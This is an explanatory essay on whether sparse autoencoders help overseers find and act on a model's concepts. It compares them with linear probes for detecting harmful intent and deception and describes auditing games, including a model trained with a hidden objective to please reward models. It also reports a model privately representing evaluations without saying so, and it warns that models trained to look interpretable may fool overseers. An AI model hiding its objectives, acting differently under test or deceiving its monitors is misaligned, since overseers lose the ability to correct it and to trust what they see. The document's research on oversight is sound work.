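An overseer who wants to explain or change a model's behaviour needs the latent to play the causal role its label suggests. For example, switching off a latent labelled "this is a test" should make the model act as it does outside tests. Even a perfect match in use doesn't guarantee this, because a latent can be active in exactly the right cases without affecting the rest of the model. The overseer therefore needs an axis match between the dictionary and the model's own computation. Goel, Kauvar and Turner report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour.

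Finally, the concept shouldn't be one of many equally good descriptions of the same activity. This requires an axis match between dictionaries from different runs, which matters more for some conclusions than for others. If two dictionaries divide up a region differently but flag the same tests, the overseer can use either. But finding no latent for deceiving the user doesn't reassure the overseer if the next run finds one. A large dictionary can also contain a good match by luck. In Klotz and colleagues' experiments, even untrained dictionaries matched the marked concepts increasingly well as they grew from 128 to 4,096 latents.

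A geometric match is enough for one common task, detecting a concept for which the overseer has labelled examples. The overseer can use the examples to train a linear probe, which can use any direction in the model's activity, so it doesn't matter where the axes lie. The axes matter most to someone who has no examples and must read through a list of units to find out which concepts the model represents.

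### The problem of rare concepts

A dictionary can't meet any of these needs for a concept it doesn't contain, and training favours common concepts. Suppose a feature is active at strength $a$ on a share $p$ of tokens, and its direction is at right angles to all the others. Leaving it out of the dictionary adds $pa^2$ to the average squared error. Omitting a feature present in 1 of 10 million tokens therefore adds only 1/10,000 as much error as omitting an equally strong one present in 1 of 1,000, and the rarer feature would have to be 100 times as strong to add the same amount.

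The L1 penalty doesn't remove this disadvantage. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, giving the feature its own latent lowers the total cost by

$$p\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

as long as $a$ is greater than $\lambda/2$. The saving is positive however rare the feature is, so a dictionary with latents to spare would include it. A real dictionary has a limited number, and a small refinement of a common concept is often a better use of one. Suppose an extra latent improves the description of the common feature slightly, cutting the squared error by 0.01 each time that feature appears. Ignoring the penalty, the average saving is $10^{-5}$ per token. A latent for the rare feature, at strength 1, would save only $10^{-7}$.

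Rare features are also slow to learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that the average update to an isolated feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature is active. In batches of 4,096 tokens, the common feature appears about four times per batch, and the rare one appears about once every 2,400 batches. The paper also proposes a training rule that divides out this frequency, and reports that it helps autoencoders learn rare features. The rule can speed up learning, but it doesn't supply more examples or latents.

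Klotz and colleagues give a small example from vision. Very few birds in their photographs had purple underparts, and the autoencoder never learned a dedicated latent for this attribute. The closest latent retrieved four images, none of which showed it.

A latent that has learned a rare concept is easy to mistake for a useless one. If the concept occurs independently in 1 of 10 million tokens, a perfect detector has a 37% chance of never activating in a sample of 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues' test would then classify it as dead. A detector that fired wrongly on just 1 token in 100,000 would also make a poor alarm, because it would produce 100 false alarms for every real case.

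Some concepts that matter for safety are common in text. Lying, for example, comes up often in novels, news and court reports. But a latent for lying as a topic may not help an overseer, who needs to know when the model itself is lying, and the text used to train the dictionary may contain almost no examples of that. An overseer could train the dictionary on text chosen to contain more of them. If the concept appeared in 1 of 1,000 tokens there, its weight would rise 10,000-fold. But the overseer must already have examples to choose such text, and with enough examples they could train a linear probe instead.

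### Detecting what people already know to look for

Linear probes have usually been hard to beat. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, according to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues on the team published a comparison of sparse autoencoders and linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe on the model's own activity was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training examples. A single autoencoder latent did badly even on the training examples. Probes that combined about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap.

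The failure on unfamiliar requests counts most against the hope that sparsity recovers human concepts. If a handful of latents captured what people mean by harmful intent, they should work on new cases at least as well as a direction fitted to examples. Peng and colleagues report that the team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

The comparison on 113 classification tasks, described earlier, supports the same conclusion. It included tests with few examples, with very uneven numbers of positive and negative cases, and with some wrong labels, all of which an overseer is likely to face. Classifiers that used latents did no better than ordinary ones under any of these conditions.

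*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared how well probes detected deception in Gemma 2 27B from the model's ordinary activity and from sparse autoencoder latents at one layer, about two-thirds of the way through. The latents scored the same or slightly lower on most datasets, so they kept most of the information about deception but rarely made it easier to detect. The main exception was a setting that involved pressure to cause harm, where the latents improved some probes and seemed to help separate deception from other safety-related signals.

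A probe learns from labelled examples and can use information that an autoencoder's reconstruction loses, so these results don't show that the latents fail to match human concepts. A probe can also learn the wrong boundary, and its weights have no readable description of what it responds to. Still, an overseer who only needs to detect a known danger has little reason to insist on an axis match.

*At the Edge of Understanding* reports that removing selected sparse directions from a language model made it more resistant to harmful adversarial inputs without weakening its general reasoning. The directions therefore played some causal role in the model's behavior, but a direction needn't match any one human concept for its removal to help block attacks.

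### Auditing for what people don't know to look for

An overseer may suspect that something is wrong with a model without knowing what. In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described an "auditing game" for practising this situation. One researcher secretly modifies a network, for instance to make it classify any image with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher then has to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors.

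Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran a version of the game with a language model in 2025. They trained the model to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective. Three found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which had access to neither the model's weights nor its training data, did not find it.

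This is a success for sparse dictionaries, and it fits the distinction Peng and colleagues draw between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones. As in the headline example, a latent that missed many cases could still lead a team to the right idea. The result doesn't show what the dictionary could have done alone, because the successful teams also had other evidence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents an alternative audit tool that replaces the sparse code with ordinary text. One copy of the language model turns an activation vector into a description, another tries to rebuild the vector from that description, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model represented its situation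 as an evaluation but didn't mention this in its output. On a benchmark built around a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with the tool outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data.

The descriptions are readable because they have to be written in language, so sparsity isn't the only way to connect a model's activity to words people know. However, the training objective doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. If a model has a concept that people lack, its description may use the nearest familiar one, and a fluent sentence could hide the difference even better than the label "sentiment neuron" did. Because of concerns like this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods.

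### How interpretability teams rely on sparse dictionaries now

Sparse autoencoders are now one of several tools used at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that these and related tools have taught the company a great deal, but that they "don't speak for themselves", because people still have to interpret their complicated outputs. A month later, in the June *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson called sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool" and introduced a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

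*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the Anthropic team historically focused mainly on understanding models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the year before the December update, the team shifted substantially towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so overseers have more need to inspect the models' internal activity directly. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Another reason is that investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved. The shift makes a complete list of a model's concepts a less urgent goal, but it is not a judgement against sparse dictionaries.

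A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress directly, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues. In his talk, Nanda said that attempts at near-complete understanding had contributed nothing useful to research on models that recognise when they are being tested, but that subtracting a model's activity on one prompt from its activity on another had worked. That method needs a pair of prompts that differ in the right concept, but no dictionary.

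Cammarata, at Goodfire, prefers to study neurons directly and reports similar findings in models with up to trillions of parameters, while some of his colleagues continue to improve sparse dictionaries. Barez and colleagues are unsure whether current methods, sparse or otherwise, can handle the crucial failures that behavioural tests miss.

### Whether concepts become more human and then less so

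All these tools depend on models having concepts that people can understand, and that may change as models improve. Hubinger's 2019 essay describes a conjecture about this that he attributes to Olah. Under this conjecture, very simple models, such as a linear regression with a few coefficients, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused approximations instead. As capability rises further, the concepts become crisper and more human until models reach roughly human-level performance, after which the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

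Olah's evidence for the middle of the curve was that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. Cammarata's results complicate this evidence, because his version of InceptionV1 became readable without getting larger, and his smallest networks had broad concepts rather than confused ones. Some of the confusion Olah saw may therefore have come from faulty architecture or weak tools rather than a lack of capacity.

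The clearest support for the decline comes from chess, where AlphaZero's agreement with Stockfish's measure of threats rose and then fell as AlphaZero grew stronger. But a general model's ability, unlike chess strength, doesn't fall on a single scale. The model could be far past human level in one subject and well below it in another, so its concepts might be alien in protein chemistry while still confused in everyday physics. For oversight, the curve matters for concepts like deception, where nobody has measured it.

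Hubinger suspects that the final decline occurs partly because the overseer is an unaided person. An amplified overseer, meaning a person assisted by AI, might keep up with the model, so that interpretability levels off or keeps rising. The grandmasters' progress with AlphaZero's ideas suggests that people can learn some unfamiliar concepts with help. But an AI assistant could explain a concept incorrectly, so the person would need some way to check it.

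Olah and his co-authors warned that a model trained to look right in an interface may learn to fool the people using it. The same danger applies to the more direct approach of training models to have readable concepts, whatever readability score is used, including one based on sparse latents.

### Concepts that depend on goals and observers

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the decline should be mild, because capable systems should keep arriving at the same concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that systems arrive at the same concepts only when they are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", even if it sees the same scenes as one with a colour camera. A system with unlimited memory may not need general concepts at all.

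The essay's best example is about goals. A program moves a cursor around a 6 by 6 grid of black and white pixels and can flip the pixel under the cursor. If it scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half, a short program will use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". If it instead scores points for black pixels in the central 4 by 4 square and white pixels around the rim, a short program will use "middle" and "rim". The world, senses and memory are the same in both cases, and only the goal differs.

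A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that similar senses aren't necessary. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts once human capabilities grew enough. Similar goals aren't necessary either, as long as the goals demand fairly general capabilities and the system achieves them. On this account, each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions. Very capable systems can use nearly all of them, and narrower systems use different subsets. The pixel game would then be weak evidence, because each learner needs only one narrow skill.

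The reply makes the hypothesis harder to refute with toy examples, but also harder to test, since a defender can explain any mismatch by saying that one of the systems wasn't general enough. It also helps an overseer less than it seems to, because a model that could use the human concept of deception may be using a narrower one that suits its current task. To predict the model's behaviour, an overseer needs to know which concept it is using.

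*Natural Abstractions*, an assessment of Wentworth's research programme, formally proves several of the programme's results, then criticises its progress, relevance to alignment and research methods. It also distinguishes the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that a particular piece of mathematics, based on redundant information, describes them. The distinction matters because a proof about the mathematics isn't evidence that trained systems behave accordingly. For example, experiments are still needed to find out whether the concepts inside a language model meet the conditions of Wentworth and Lorell's later theorem.

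According to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, if the hypothesis is false, a machine's internal concepts might be unable to represent the meaning of human words faithfully, so it couldn't robustly follow instructions as people intend them. Interpretability would then offer at best weak correlations that don't generalise well.

### What sparsity adds to the hope

One argument for shared concepts resembles an argument for sparsity. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* notes that describing an apple atom by atom takes about $10^{25}$ degrees of freedom, while describing it as an object takes only a few variables, such as position and momentum. Any system that models the world has a strong incentive to use such a compression, and the essay predicts that animal brains, human brains, vision models and even video codecs will converge on it.

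But, as with the temperature of a gas, this kind of compression reduces the number of variables but not the number active at once. The pixel game shows how compression and sparsity can conflict. A penalty on long programs favours the concept "top half" because it replaces a separate rule for every pixel. A sparse autoencoder that had to record the cursor's exact position could use 36 latents, one for each pixel, with only one active at a time. Adding a "top half" latent would make two active and improve nothing, so a sparsity penalty would remove the concept that the penalty on long programs produces.

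So enforcing sparsity on a dictionary leaves the natural abstraction hope about as plausible as it was before. It can't change which concepts the model has already formed, and it can make shared concepts easier or harder to see. Where concepts are sparse and vary independently, finding the same ones in several unrelated models is modest evidence for the hope. A dictionary that splits up a general concept is weak evidence against the hope, because the model may still have that concept. Training a model with sparse connections could in principle do more, but such models are too inefficient to replace the most capable ones.

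The concepts that overseers care about most, such as deception, depend less on physical features than the concept of an apple does. People count a forged invoice as deception but usually not a bluff in poker, and they disagree about a tactful omission. Those boundaries depend on what people expect of one another. A language model can learn them from human writing, but further training on other goals may shift them. An overseer would need to test the model's concept on such borderline cases and repeat the tests after each round of training.
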